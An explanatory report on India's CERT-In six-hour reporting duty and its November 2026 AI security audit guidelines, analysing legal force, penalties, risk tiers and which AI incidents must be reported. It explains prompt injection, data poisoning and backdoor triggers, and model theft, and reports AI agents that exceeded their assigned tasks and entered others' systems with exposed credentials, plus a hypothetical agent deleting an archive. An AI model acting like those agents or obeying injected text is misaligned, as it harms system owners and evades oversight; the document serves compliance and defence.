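# India's six-hour reporting rule for AI security incidents

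## CERT-In and the six-hour reporting duty of 2022

On 4 November 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), India's national agency for cyber incidents, issued guidelines on how organisations should audit the security of their artificial intelligence (AI) systems. According to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026), government and private bodies must report all AI-related security incidents to CERT-In within six hours. Since 2022, a CERT-In order backed by criminal penalties has already required companies and government bodies to report twenty types of cyber incident, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours.

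What the November guidelines add therefore depends on what the 2022 order already covers and on how Indian law treats guidelines as opposed to orders. This distinction matters all the more because, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026), the November document cites no legal provision as its basis, gives no start date and sets no consequence for organisations that ignore it.

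### The agency and its powers

CERT-In, part of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), has operated since 2004. Its present legal status dates from 27 October 2009, when the central government appointed it the national agency for incident response under section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000, the country's main statute on computers and electronic records. According to PIB, the government's press office, CERT-In handled more than 2.9 million cyber incidents in 2025 and issued 1,530 alerts and 65 advisories. PIB also reports that the agency has approved, or "empanelled", 231 firms to carry out security audits.

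Section 70B gives CERT-In a list of tasks, in subsection (4), and a separate power to compel. CERT-In recites the tasks at the start of its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) (the "2022 Directions"), the order that created the six-hour limit. CERT-In is to collect, analyse and circulate information on cyber incidents, forecast them and issue alerts, take emergency measures, and coordinate the response. It is also to "issue guidelines, advisories, vulnerability notes and whitepapers" on security practice and incident reporting.

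To carry out those tasks, CERT-In "may call for information and give direction" under subsection (6) to service providers, intermediaries (businesses such as telecom operators and online platforms that carry or store other people's data), data centres, companies "and any other person". Subsection (7) makes it an offence to withhold the information or disobey the direction. MeitY's *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023), a memorandum the ministry sent to government departments after Parliament amended the Act, contains the current wording of both subsections.

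### Directions, guidelines and advisories

A direction is an order under subsection (6), and anyone who disobeys it risks prosecution. CERT-In issues guidelines and advisories under subsection (4), which also covers white papers, and subsection (7) attaches no penalty to them. In practice, a guideline sets out at length what CERT-In considers sound security for a sector or technology. An advisory is shorter and more urgent, describing a current threat and recommending countermeasures. An advisory dated 15 October 2026 and rated critical, listed on the agency's web page *Advisories*, warned that AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step work by issuing commands and using software tools) had gained unauthorised access to Indian systems, in some cases while researchers were evaluating the agents.

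A guideline can be worded as firmly as an order, so its tone doesn't reliably show its legal force. CERT-In mixes the language of obligation and advice in its *OEM and technology providers guidelines*, a 2026 document for equipment makers and technology suppliers, where it calls the text "enhanced cybersecurity compliance guidelines / recommendations". A guideline may also repeat a duty that is binding for another reason. Mondaq's *CERT-In's AI cybersecurity blueprint* reports that CERT-In's 2026 blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks calls on organisations to report incidents in time "in accordance with CERT-In's 2022 Directions". An organisation that reports late breaks the Directions, whatever the blueprint's legal status.

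Rule 15 of the Government of India's *Information Technology (The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team ...) Rules, 2013* (2014), or the 2013 Rules, blurs the line between directions and advisories. The central government issued the 2013 Rules in 2014 under section 70B(5), which lets it regulate how CERT-In works. Rule 15 lets a senior CERT-In officer issue "directions or advisory" to companies and others, who "shall comply with such directions or advisories". Read alone, that wording makes an advisory compulsory. But the rule concerns messages that the officer sends by signed email, fax or registered post, with a deadline for reply, which does not seem to describe a notice on a public website. The enforcement rules that follow cover unmet directions and unanswered requests for information, but not advisories. Rule 15 does not mention guidelines.

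In August 2026 a government official told the press that MeitY might soon bring into force a rule requiring intermediaries to comply with its clarifications, advisories, directions, codes of practice and guidelines, or face legal action, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). This also suggests that the guidelines do not yet bind intermediaries, since the ministry would otherwise have little need for the rule. Even if the rule takes effect, it would probably not cover a hospital or factory that runs an AI system for its own use, because neither would be acting as an intermediary.

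### From "reasonable time" to six hours

The duty to report incidents predates the six-hour limit and appears in rule 12 of the 2013 Rules. Anyone affected by an incident "may" report it. If the incident is of a type listed in an annexure to the Rules, they must report it as early as possible, while CERT-In can still act on it. Companies, data centres, intermediaries and service providers must report "within a reasonable time of occurrence or noticing the incident". The Rules set no limit in hours or days, so a company that took a week could argue that a week was reasonable, and CERT-In had no fixed deadline to cite in response.

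The later order relies on definitions in the same Rules. They define a "cyber security incident" as "any real or suspected adverse event in relation to cyber security" that violates a security policy and results in unauthorised access, disruption, unauthorised use of a computer or unauthorised changes to data. Their definition of a "cyber incident" is broader and includes events that threaten public safety, undermine public confidence or harm the national economy.

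On 28 April 2022, CERT-In replaced the requirement to report incidents within a reasonable time with a six-hour deadline. It explained in the preamble to the Directions that the information it needed to analyse incidents and coordinate a response was sometimes missing or not readily available from the organisations concerned. Under the Directions, any service provider, intermediary, data centre, body corporate or government organisation must report the cyber incidents listed in Annexure I "within 6 hours of noticing such incidents or being brought to notice" of them.

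The Directions took effect sixty days later, at the end of June 2022. CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022), an order of 27 June, moved the date to 25 September 2022 for micro, small and medium enterprises, to give them time to build the capacity to comply. Since that day the six-hour limit has applied to businesses of every size.

Many of the details come from CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022), hereafter the 2022 FAQs. According to Fox Mandal's *CERT-In Issues FAQs to Address Queries on Cyber Security Directions*, the agency published them on 18 May 2022 and answered 44 questions about its order. The 2022 FAQs show how CERT-In reads the Directions, but the agency warns on the second page that they are "not a legal document" and do not alter the Act or the Rules.

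The reporting duty covers a wide range of organisations. The Act's term "body corporate" covers companies, firms, sole traders and other groups of people who do commercial or professional work, so a two-person design studio counts as one. According to the FAQs, private citizens do not have to report. Asked whether the Directions apply to foreign firms with Indian customers, CERT-In cited the Act's provisions on territorial reach and answered that, for cyber incidents, the Directions apply to "any entity whatsoever".

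The Directions name government organisations, but neither the subsection that gives CERT-In its power nor the one that sets the penalty mentions them. A ministry or municipal office would have to count as a "person" before a court could punish it for failing to report an incident.

The six hours start when a company learns of an incident. Under the 2013 Rules, the reasonable time for reporting could run from the "occurrence" of an incident, but the Directions omit that word. If an intruder enters a company's network in January and the company finds out in June, the report is due within six hours of the discovery. CERT-In gave essentially this answer when asked about incidents that stay hidden for a long time. A call from a customer, a supplier or a security researcher also starts the six hours, because it counts as "being brought to notice".

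If an attack on an outsourcing firm's servers exposes a client's data, the firm and the client must each report the incident if they notice it, and they cannot agree by contract that only one of them will. The statutory duty also overrides confidentiality clauses. CERT-In accepts an incomplete first report, with the rest to follow "within reasonable time".

CERT-In also imposed two technical duties that make the reports usable. Organisations must enable logging in all their information and communication systems and keep the logs securely for a rolling period of 180 days. They must hand over the logs with an incident report or whenever CERT-In orders it. They must also synchronise those systems' clocks with the time servers of two public bodies, the National Informatics Centre and the National Physical Laboratory, or with servers traceable to them. Organisations whose systems span several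 countries may use another accurate time source if it does not deviate from the Indian ones.

The clock rule exists because an attack usually passes through several machines, often in more than one organisation, and investigators reconstruct it by putting the machines' log entries in chronological order. If one server's clock runs four minutes fast, a stolen password may seem to have been used before it was stolen.

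The Directions and CERT-In's FAQs differ on where organisations must store their logs. The Directions require storage "within the Indian jurisdiction". In one FAQ answer, CERT-In allows storage abroad if the organisation can produce the logs in a reasonable time, but in the next it tells service providers with users in India to keep their logs in Indian jurisdiction. A company that stores its logs abroad would be relying on an FAQ answer that, according to CERT-In, does not change the law.

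The order also requires every organisation to name a point of contact for CERT-In and to give the agency information or help on demand. Data centres, cloud providers and virtual private network operators must keep customer records for at least five years, and cryptocurrency businesses must keep identity and transaction records for five years.

### The twenty types of incident

Annexure I to the Directions lists what organisations must report. It mixes methods of attack, results of attack and kinds of target, so the same event can fit several entries.

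Seven entries cover intrusion and disruption: probing of critical networks, compromise of critical systems, unauthorised access to systems or data, website defacement, malicious code such as ransomware, attacks on servers and routers, and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops responding. Four cover deception and account takeover, including phishing, fake mobile apps and unauthorised access to social media accounts. Data breaches and data leaks have separate entries. The FAQs explain that in a breach someone takes information without the owner's permission, while a leak may be accidental, caused for example by a wrong setting or a user's error.

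The remaining seven are defined by the technology under attack. They include critical infrastructure and industrial control systems, applications such as e-government and e-commerce, internet-connected devices, digital payments, cloud computing, and a mixed group that includes big data, blockchain, robotics and drones. The last entry, number xx, covers "Attacks or malicious/ suspicious activities affecting systems/ servers/software/ applications" that are "related to Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning".

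That wording is broader than most of the list. The entry on servers, for example, requires an attack. The entries on cloud computing, on the mixed group and on AI add "suspicious activities". Read literally, they make an unexplained series of logins to a machine that trains models reportable before anyone has established an attack. Before November 2026, practitioners had already concluded that organisations must report AI-related cybersecurity incidents to CERT-In within six hours, as Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, states.

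Taken literally, Annexure I would bury the agency. Phishing alone reaches most companies every day, and the Directions contain no threshold of size or harm. CERT-In supplied one in the FAQs, in the second half of an answer about incomplete forms. There it wrote that an incident should reach it within six hours if it is of a type in Annexure I and also meets these criteria:

- it is severe (denial of service, intrusion or the spread of ransomware, for example) and affects any part of the public information infrastructure, including backbone networks;
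- it is a data breach or a data leak;
- it is one of the "large-scale or most frequent incidents", such as intrusions into computers or websites;
- it affects the safety of human beings.

CERT-In does not spell out whether one criterion is enough. It must be, since almost no incident would meet all four.

Most of this list comes from Rule 11 of the 2013 Rules, which sets the order in which CERT-In assigns its own staff and resources to incidents. Threats to physical safety come first, then severe incidents on the public information infrastructure, then "large-scale or most frequent incidents". The FAQs repeat those categories almost word for word and add ransomware, breaches and leaks. CERT-In took a scheme for deciding whom to help first and turned it into a test of who must report within six hours, which may explain why the criteria fit that purpose badly. It makes sense for an agency to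 plan its work around the most frequent incidents, but requiring urgent reports of them brings back the everyday intrusions that a threshold should filter out.

The threshold matters for AI systems. Suppose an outsider tampers with a retailer's demand-forecasting model, but no data leaves the company and nobody is in danger. The event falls under entry xx, so the text of the Directions requires a report within six hours. Under the FAQs, it probably meets none of the criteria, and the retailer would have only the older duty to report as early as possible. A cautious lawyer would advise the retailer to report within six hours anyway, because a court would apply the Directions and would not have to defer to the FAQs.

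### The penalty

When CERT-In issued the Directions, disobeying them carried up to one year in prison, a fine of up to one lakh (100,000) rupees, or both. The fine was trivial for a large company. Parliament raised the maximum fine under section 70B(7) to one crore (10 million) rupees in the Ministry of Law and Justice's *The Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2023* (2023), which revised the penalties in dozens of older statutes. The rest of the penalty is unchanged. The new maximum has applied since 30 November 2023, the date MeitY (2023) set in the official gazette.

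The 2023 Act kept the prison term for failing to obey CERT-In, even though Parliament passed it to decriminalise minor offences and did so elsewhere in the Information Technology Act. For example, a certifying authority that fails to surrender a suspended licence now faces a civil penalty instead of prison.

Section 3 of the 2023 Act raises fines every three years by ten per cent of the "minimum amount" that a provision prescribes. Section 70B(7) prescribes only a maximum, so the increase seems not to apply and the ceiling should remain at one crore. According to PIB, a second Jan Vishwas Bill, of 2026, proposes amendments to 79 central Acts. The penalty could change again if the bill would amend section 70B.

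Breaches of the 2013 Rules carry a smaller penalty. Section 45 of the Information Technology Act, in the version that MeitY reproduces, covers breaches of "rules, regulations, directions or orders" for which the Act has no separate sanction. It allows a penalty of up to one lakh (100,000) rupees, and a company may also have to pay up to ten lakh (one million) rupees in compensation to the person affected. A company that took months to report an incident not subject to the six-hour limit could therefore still be liable under section 45. Neither section 45 nor section 70B(7) lists guidelines.

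Prosecution is discretionary and takes time. Under rules 16 to 20 of the 2013 Rules, the responsible officer first reports the failure to the head of CERT-In within two days of the deadline. A review committee of senior officials, chaired by the ministry's top civil servant, then considers whether to treat the failure as an offence. The head of CERT-In authorises an officer to file a complaint in court only after that review. The FAQs add a promise that the agency will use its power "reasonably and on occasions when the non-compliance is deliberate". But section 70B(7) punishes anyone who "fails" to comply and does not mention intent, so a company that missed the deadline through confusion would depend on the agency's restraint.

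## What the November 2026 guidelines require

CERT-In published the November guidelines after three weeks of security alarms. On 15 October 2026, it issued its advisory on AI agents that had entered Indian systems. A few days later, it warned of compromised keys behind digital certificates from eMudhra, according to Business Standard's *Govt plans cyber audit as digital fault lines emerge amid security breaches* (2026). eMudhra, a licensed certifying authority in Bengaluru, has issued more than 60 million certificates.

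A browser uses such a certificate to check that a website is genuine. The site proves its identity with a secret number, the private key, which must be practically impossible to guess. CERT-In attributed the compromise to "insufficient cryptographic randomness" in generating the keys. An attacker who knows how a weak key generator works can narrow down the possible keys, find the right one and impersonate the site.

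Late on 21 October, CERT-In told organisations to patch flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, after a global outage linked to those flaws. Sergey Lozhkin of the security firm Kaspersky told Business Standard that attackers could use the flaws to run malicious code and take control of servers. Patching was also harder than it sounded because, as Don Smith of Sophos, another security firm, pointed out, organisations can have PHP inside their hosting platforms and third-party products without knowing it.

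By 22 October the central government was planning a high-level meeting to review the damage these incidents might have done to Indian companies. A senior official told the newspaper that companies' preparedness was "very weak", especially among micro, small and medium enterprises. The official said that some credentials were stored in plain text and that most passwords were still the installation defaults. *The new rules of cybersecurity* (2026), an opinion column published in Business Standard five days later, argued that regulation should go beyond compliance and prioritise speed and preparedness.

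The only evidence that the November guidelines were the government's response to the events of October is the timing. A document that covers nine audit domains probably took longer than two weeks to write, and CERT-In had been working on the subject for months. Its 25 May blueprint already had a chapter on adopting and governing AI systems securely (CERT-In, 2026). The weak keys and PHP flaws were also not faults in an AI system, so an AI audit would not have been the obvious way to find them.

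### The document and its reporting clause

This section is based on two newspaper reports, Business Standard's of 4 November and Hindustan Times' of 5 November, and not on the text of the guidelines. Business Standard describes the document as "comprehensive guidelines" for security audits of AI in enterprises, and gives no document number or page count. It paraphrases the six-hour clause instead of quoting it, so the words "all" and "must", which determine the clause's scope, may be the newspaper's own.

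A reporting deadline is slightly odd in an audit guideline, because incidents don't follow an audit schedule. CERT-In may be directly requiring organisations to report incidents whenever they occur, or it may be asking auditors to check that organisations have the staff and procedures to report within six hours. Business Standard's wording fits the first reading better. In practice, an organisation would probably face both requirements, since an auditor examining its incident response would want to know how it meets the deadline.

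CERT-In says a separate AI audit is needed because AI governance "cannot be addressed solely through ethical principles or conventional cybersecurity controls". It wants organisations to combine accountability, technical testing and control of data and models with continuous monitoring, human oversight, incident response and third-party assurance. A conventional security audit would already cover some of this, such as who can log in to the server that runs a model, but it would not normally check where the training data came from or whether a user could prompt the model to reveal it.

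### Four risk tiers

Every AI system, whatever sector it serves, has to go into one of four tiers: low, moderate, high or critical. Business Standard lists the main factors:

- the severity of an AI-related security incident;
- how autonomously the model or agent makes decisions;
- the sensitivity, scale and exposure of the data affected;
- whether the organisation can reverse the damage or recover the data.

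The newspaper describes severity and data in terms of an incident that has already happened. But an organisation needs to know the tier beforehand to plan its audits, so CERT-In presumably means the worst incident the system could plausibly suffer.

Business Standard does not report how the factors combine, and the method could change a system's tier. For example, a hospital might use a model to summarise patient records. The data are highly sensitive and a leak would be irreversible, but the model makes no decisions and a doctor reads every summary. The system is high or critical if the worst factor sets the tier, but it might be moderate if the factors are averaged. Unless CERT-In specifies the method, two hospitals with the same software could arrive at different tiers.

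The tier presumably determines the depth, frequency and independence of the audit. According to the same report, CERT-In assigns the tier "on the basis of" those features, but taken literally, that would require an organisation to know what audit a system gets before it could work out the tier. The tier also determines how much documentation the organisation must keep, how closely people must oversee the system, and which monitoring, reporting and assurance requirements apply.

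In auditing, depth usually means how thoroughly a system is examined, for example by reading the organisation's policies or by having testers attack the model. Independence usually refers to whether the audit is done by the team that built the system, a separate internal department or an outside firm. Human oversight could range from reviewing a sample of the system's decisions each month to approving each decision before it takes effect. Business Standard does not report the intervals between audits, the tier at which an organisation would need an outside auditor, or whether that auditor would have to be empanelled by CERT-In.

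Small firms and startups get no exemptions or relaxed standards for high-risk and critical systems, according to Hindustan Times. CERT-In has been more lenient in the past, giving small enterprises about three extra months to prepare for the 2022 Directions, and its website offers them a separate set of 15 basic security controls. The stricter approach makes sense if the tiers are meant to reflect potential harm, because a ten-person startup whose model screens loan applications for several banks can expose as much personal data as a large company.

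Compliance will still be expensive for a startup, which has fewer people to document a model, monitor it and answer an auditor's questions. The official quoted in October said smaller enterprises were the least prepared. Hindustan Times' wording covers only the upper two tiers, so CERT-In could be more lenient with small firms' low-risk and moderate-risk systems. The wording also gives a small firm a reason to classify its system as moderate-risk if it can.

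### Nine audit domains

The tier does not change the list of subjects that an audit must cover. Enterprises should audit every system across nine domains, whatever its risk category. Business Standard names these:

- accountability and governance;
- the lifecycle, quality and privacy of data;
- model risk management;
- fairness and bias;
- explainability of AI systems.

The newspaper runs the names together in one sentence, so the second line could be one domain or as many as three. Its list therefore omits between two and four of the nine domains. Incident response may well be one of them, since CERT-In mentions it among the requirements for effective assurance.

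Governance and accountability concern who in the organisation is responsible for a system and who can switch it off. A data lifecycle audit traces data from collection through training and use to deletion. Model risk management, a term familiar from banking, means identifying where a model's outputs could be wrong and limiting the harm when they are. Explainability is how well an organisation can account for a particular output, such as a refused loan.

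Several of these go well beyond security in the usual sense. A hiring model that marks down applicants from one region is unfair even if nobody has attacked it. Including bias in a security audit has some technical justification, because an attacker can produce the same pattern by tampering with training data, and an auditor who looks only at the model's decisions may not be able to tell whether that happened. But organisations will also need auditors with skills that a network security specialist may not have.

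All nine domains apply to every tier, so even a low-risk system needs a fairness check and a privacy check. The tier presumably decides how much work each check takes. For a tool that searches a company's public press releases, an auditor might need one page to record that the tool holds no personal data and makes no decisions about people.

### Whether the six hours apply to every tier

Business Standard reports that the clause covers "all" AI-related security incidents. It mentions no exception for low-risk or moderate-risk systems, so on that wording the six-hour rule applies to them too.

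The requirements that vary with the tier include "reporting". This more likely means routine reporting, such as how often the people running a system must present audit findings to management, than a six-hour limit for critical systems and a longer one for the rest. The word appears between monitoring and assurance, in a description of how organisations supervise their systems. If the six-hour limit applied only to certain tiers, a news report with that limit in its headline would probably have mentioned the restriction.

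An organisation would gain little from the narrower reading, because the 2022 Directions have no risk tiers and their entry on AI includes attacks on low-risk systems. There is also a practical reason not to exempt low-risk systems. A company may classify a chatbot as low-risk because it handles no sensitive data, but an intruder who takes over its server may be able to reach other systems from there.

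The tier could still affect how many incidents operators report to CERT-In, because they will notice fewer attacks if low-risk systems get lighter monitoring. The October advisory shows how serious this problem can be, since none of the organisations whose systems the AI developers' agents had entered detected the access themselves.

### Logs, clocks and traceability

As in the 2022 Directions, CERT-In wants enterprises that conduct AI security audits to keep logs for 180 days and synchronise their clocks. It now specifies that the synchronisation should cover all AI components.

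An AI application usually has several components, and each may write its own log. When a customer types a question into a chatbot, the application adds the company's standing instructions, a search tool fetches relevant documents, and a model, often on another firm's servers, writes the answer. If the chatbot is an agent, it may also call a program that changes a booking or issues a refund.

Suppose the chatbot issues a refund that nobody authorised. The company suspects prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in the system's input, in this case by hiding them in a document that the search tool fetched. To confirm this, investigators must show that the model received the document before it ordered the refund. The two events may be a second apart, so a clock that runs two seconds fast could reverse their order in the records and lead investigators to rule out the document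 that caused the refund. The same error would matter little in an investigation of a break-in that lasted days.

CERT-In also wants companies to be able to trace their training data, configurations, prompts and system changes at every stage of an AI system's life, in a form that can be "independently verified", Business Standard reports. Investigators need this information, as well as logs of when events happened, to find out why a model behaved as it did.

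Traceability matters most for data poisoning, which is tampering with training data to change how a model behaves. Suppose an attacker alters a bank's fraud-detection data on 10 January, the bank trains a new model on it in March, and staff notice in November that the model is ignoring one kind of fraud. If the bank keeps its logs only for the required 180 days, it will have deleted the entries showing who opened the data file in July. If it also keeps a record of the training data for the life of the model, staff can still see that the file changed. A company that deletes everything after 180 days complies with the log requirement but would probably fall short of the traceability requirement.

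"Independently verified" suggests that the company's own word is not enough. One common technique is to compute a hash of each dataset, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data. The company stores the hash where the team that trains the model cannot edit it. An auditor can later recompute the hash and compare it with the stored one. A match shows that the data haven't changed since the company first recorded them, but not that they were sound to begin with.

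The word "prompts" could mean the standing instructions that a developer writes for a model, or everything that users type. It appears in the list between configurations and system changes, which suggests the developer's instructions. But a company that kept only those would have trouble investigating prompt injection, where the attacker's text arrives through the input. Keeping user input as well would help investigators, but it would also create a new risk, because people tell chatbots about their debts and illnesses, and attackers would have reason to steal an archive of that information.

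Traceability is hardest for companies that rent a model from an outside provider, because they rarely have access to its training data. They can record which version of the model they used, how they configured it and what they sent to it, but they depend on the provider for the rest. The CERT-In website already had technical guidelines on the AI bill of materials (AIBOM), an inventory of an AI system's components. A company could ask its provider for one, but a small customer has little leverage if a large provider refuses.

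### A bank's chatbot

The tier of a bank's customer-service chatbot, for example, depends heavily on what the bank allows it to do. The table applies the factors to three versions of the chatbot. The tiers shown are estimates, since the press reports give no thresholds.

| Factor | Answers questions from the bank's public web pages | Reads customers' accounts and blocks lost cards | Also makes transfers without staff approval |
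|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Customers get wrong information | Strangers see account details | Customers lose money |
| Autonomy | Writes answers only | Takes a few limited actions | Moves money by itself |
| Data | Public | Financial records of many customers | Financial records of many customers |
| Reversibility | Staff correct the answer | Staff can unblock a card but cannot recall leaked data | The bank may not recover the money |
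| Likely tier | Low | High | Critical |

The middle version of the bank's chatbot, assumed here to run on a rented model, is a high-risk system, so it would need a deeper, more frequent and more independent audit than a bot that only reads public pages. The auditors would cover all nine domains. For privacy, they might test whether one customer can get the chatbot to reveal another's balance, and for fairness, whether it serves customers equally well in Hindi, Tamil and English.

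The bank would also have to document the system more fully and supervise it more closely, for example by having an employee review the cards the chatbot has blocked. It would keep 180 days of logs from the application, the account database and the card-blocking tool, with the clocks on all three synchronized. It would need the provider's help to match those logs with the model's. It would record each change to the chatbot's instructions and each new version of the model, in a form an auditor could verify. A payments startup offering the same service would have to meet the same standards.

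If the bank later decided to let the chatbot make transfers, it would need to reassess the tier before switching the feature on. The old classification would no longer fit because the chatbot would have more autonomy and could cause larger losses, even if the model were unchanged.

The six-hour limit would apply to all three versions. If an attacker altered the simplest one to send customers to a fake login page, the bank would have to report the incident within six hours, even though it had classified the chatbot as low-risk.

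## Which AI incidents have to be reported

Business Standard paraphrases the six-hour rule as covering "all AI-related security incidents", with no definition or list of examples, so a company has to work out the scope from the wording. "AI-related" is broad enough to include a fraud in which only the fraudster used AI, but "security" would normally exclude a chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

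Under the 2013 Rules, a cyber security incident must violate a security policy and have a result such as unauthorised access or unauthorised changes to data. The policy may be "explicitly or implicitly applicable", a phrase that CERT-In repeats in the 2022 FAQs. For example, a rule against customers reading each other's records is implicit, so a company doesn't need to have written it down. Neither an attacker nor harm is part of the definition, so an incident can be an employee's mistake that exposes a database or an intrusion that does no damage.

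At a minimum, an AI security incident is an event that compromises the security of an AI system or its data. How much more the term covers depends on the kind of event.

### Attacks, agents and errors

Attacks on an AI system are the clearest case. Annexure I, the 2022 list of reportable incidents, has an entry for AI, which CERT-In's FAQs illustrate with attacks that use "deceptive data, environment manipulation etc." to corrupt a model and make it malfunction. Manipulating the environment means changing what the system perceives, for example by putting stickers on a road sign so that a car's camera misreads it. The entry also covers stealing a copy of a model without altering it, because that is still an attack on a system related to AI.

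The victim of an attack carried out with AI may not use AI at all. A criminal might use a model to write phishing emails or search a company's payroll software for flaws. The AI entry in Annexure I wouldn't apply, since it concerns the system under attack, but the entries on phishing or unauthorised access often would. CERT-In's 2026 guidelines for equipment makers count "misuse of AI models" and "automated exploit generation" (using software to write attack code) among recent cybersecurity incidents.

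Victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, because a fluent phishing email looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. The six-hour duty applies either way for the types of incident in Annexure I.

An AI agent that goes beyond its assigned task can also break into a system without anyone intending it to. In its October 2026 advisory, CERT-In grouped break-ins of this kind during research with criminals' use of agent tools, in a broad class of cyber incidents "in which the attacker was an AI agent". This fits the legal definition, which depends on authorisation and doesn't mention intent.

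The rule is harder to apply to a company's own agent. Suppose an employee tells an agent to tidy a shared folder and it deletes the accounting archive. The agent's user account had permission to delete files, but nobody had asked it to delete those. Whether the change was unauthorised depends on whether authorisation means the technical permission or the instruction. CERT-In's advisory describes agents as having exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks, which suggests that the instruction counts. But those agents were in other organisations' systems, where they had no right to be.

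Harmful errors that involve no attacker mostly fall outside the definition of a security incident. A model that misreads an X-ray or cites a law that doesn't exist may do serious damage without violating any security policy. The main exception is a leak of personal or confidential data, which can be accidental, as when a chatbot shows one customer another's address.

### How the attacks work

Prompt injection attacks work because a language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the system has fetched all reach the model as text. For example, a job applicant can add an instruction to rank their CV first, in white letters on a white page, and the screening model may follow it.

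Data poisoning works because anyone who can add or change the examples a model learns from can change the patterns it learns. A crude attack makes the model less accurate in general. A more careful one, known as a backdoor, makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, that ordinary tests are unlikely to include.

An intruder can steal a model by copying the file that holds its weights, the large set of numbers that store what the model has learned. Someone without access to the file can instead send the model a very large number of questions and train a second model on the answers, which produces an approximate copy.

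The two methods also differ in law. Copying the file is a data breach, because CERT-In's explanation of that term includes trade secrets and intellectual property. Someone who copies a model by querying it may be a paying customer who has only broken the terms of service. That would be a security incident only if the terms count as a security policy and the querying counts as unauthorised use of a computer.

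A model can leak data through its outputs without anyone breaking into the system. It can memorise parts of its training data, such as a phone number that appeared in several documents, and reproduce them when a user types the words that preceded them in the training data. Leaks also happen when the software around a model fetches documents the user has no right to see and the model summarises them.

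Agents create a further risk because they need passwords or access keys to use email, databases and payment tools. An attacker who steals an agent's key, or steers the agent by prompt injection, can do whatever the agent is allowed to do, and the logs will show only a legitimate account. Agents can also use keys that nobody gave them, as in CERT-In's October advisory, where agents read business records with credentials that organisations had left exposed in application settings and public code repositories.

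Several of these attacks can occur in one incident. If an email with hidden instructions reaches an assistant that manages a lawyer's inbox, the assistant might use its access to forward confidential contracts to a stranger. That incident would fit at least three entries in Annexure I: unauthorised access, data breach and attacks on AI systems.

### Definitions based on harm

Outside security, definitions of an AI incident are usually based on harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines it as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead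 to such harm but hasn't yet.

An incident can meet either this definition or the security one without meeting the other. A hiring model that rejects qualified women may violate their rights without any breach of security. An intruder who enters a model-training server and leaves without copying or changing anything has breached security but may have harmed nobody.

*AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025), a discussion paper from the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, builds on the same idea. It lists nine kinds of harm, adding financial loss, damage to reputation and psychological distress, among others. The ninth, "AI-enabled harms or cyber incidents", includes malfunctions, discriminatory outcomes, deepfakes and misinformation.

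They describe each incident by the event that triggered it, the AI component at fault and the principle of responsible AI it violated, such as fairness or privacy. The component may be the training data, the model, the cloud service it runs on or the user's understanding of AI. An incident could therefore start with a doctor who trusts a diagnostic tool more than its accuracy justifies.

In their glossary, Raju and Ravindran also count unauthorised access and disruption of service as harms in themselves, so their definition would include most security incidents as well as the biased hiring model. They use a separate term, "near miss", for events that could have led to an incident.

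Raju and Ravindran think CERT-In's reporting rules are insufficient for AI because AI incidents include intangible harms beyond conventional cyber threats. Since no equivalent of CERT-In exists for such incidents, they propose an independent ombudsman to run a "federated" national database. Regional and sector databases would hold their own records, and the national one would query them when needed.

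Developers and deployers of high-risk public AI systems would have to report incidents, as would organisations that use AI in their daily work. Citizens could also submit reports, and software would collect cases from news articles and legal documents. The experts whom Raju and Ravindran consulted recommended that the database only gather incidents at first. It could later monitor them and eventually take on a regulator's role. Compulsory reporting would address a gap in existing international databases, which, according to the paper, miss incidents because AI companies have no duty to submit them.

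The Indian government's plans for a database predate the paper. Raju and Ravindran recount that an earlier official report on AI governance proposed that a technical secretariat set up and run one. The report was by a subcommittee working under a group chaired by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. The database would hold "problems experienced in the real world" to help prevent the same failures from recurring. According to PIB, MeitY then appointed a committee in July 2025 to draft what became the AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, and instructed it to draw on existing laws and public feedback.

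Reports to a repository of that kind can wait for a careful account of what went wrong, because its users want to find patterns across many cases. CERT-In wants reports early so that it can help contain an attack and warn other likely targets. A biased model may deserve a detailed entry in the database, but a report within six hours would give a cyber response team little to act on.

Raju and Ravindran also mention a policy report by the National Cyber and AI Center that combined the two approaches, calling for organisations to classify their AI systems by risk and notify CERT-In within six hours. So a six-hour rule specifically for AI had been proposed more than a year before the November guidelines.

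### Six cases

The table applies three tests to six invented cases. The first test is the text of Annexure I. The second is the set of severity conditions that CERT-In added in the FAQs, which cover severe attacks on public information infrastructure, data breaches and leaks, large-scale or frequent incidents, and threats to human safety. The third is the November wording as Business Standard reports it.

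| Case | Annexure I | FAQ severity conditions | November wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot tricked into leaking customer records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoned file found before release | Yes, if someone tampered with the company's data | Only if the attacker broke in | Probably |
| Safeguard bypassed, no data lost | Yes, read literally | Usually no | Only if "all" includes minor incidents |
| Biased lending model | No | No | Only if "security" includes unfair outcomes |
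| Payment fraud using a cloned voice | Probably, as spoofing | Probably not | Only if "AI-related" includes the attacker's tools |
| Outside developer's agent reading company files | Yes | Yes | Yes, on CERT-In's own usage |

In the first case, a customer of an online shop gets its support chatbot to show other people's orders. This is both an attack on an AI application and a data breach, so it meets the FAQ conditions. Neither CERT-In's list nor the FAQs set a minimum number of records, so exposing one person's address would be enough.

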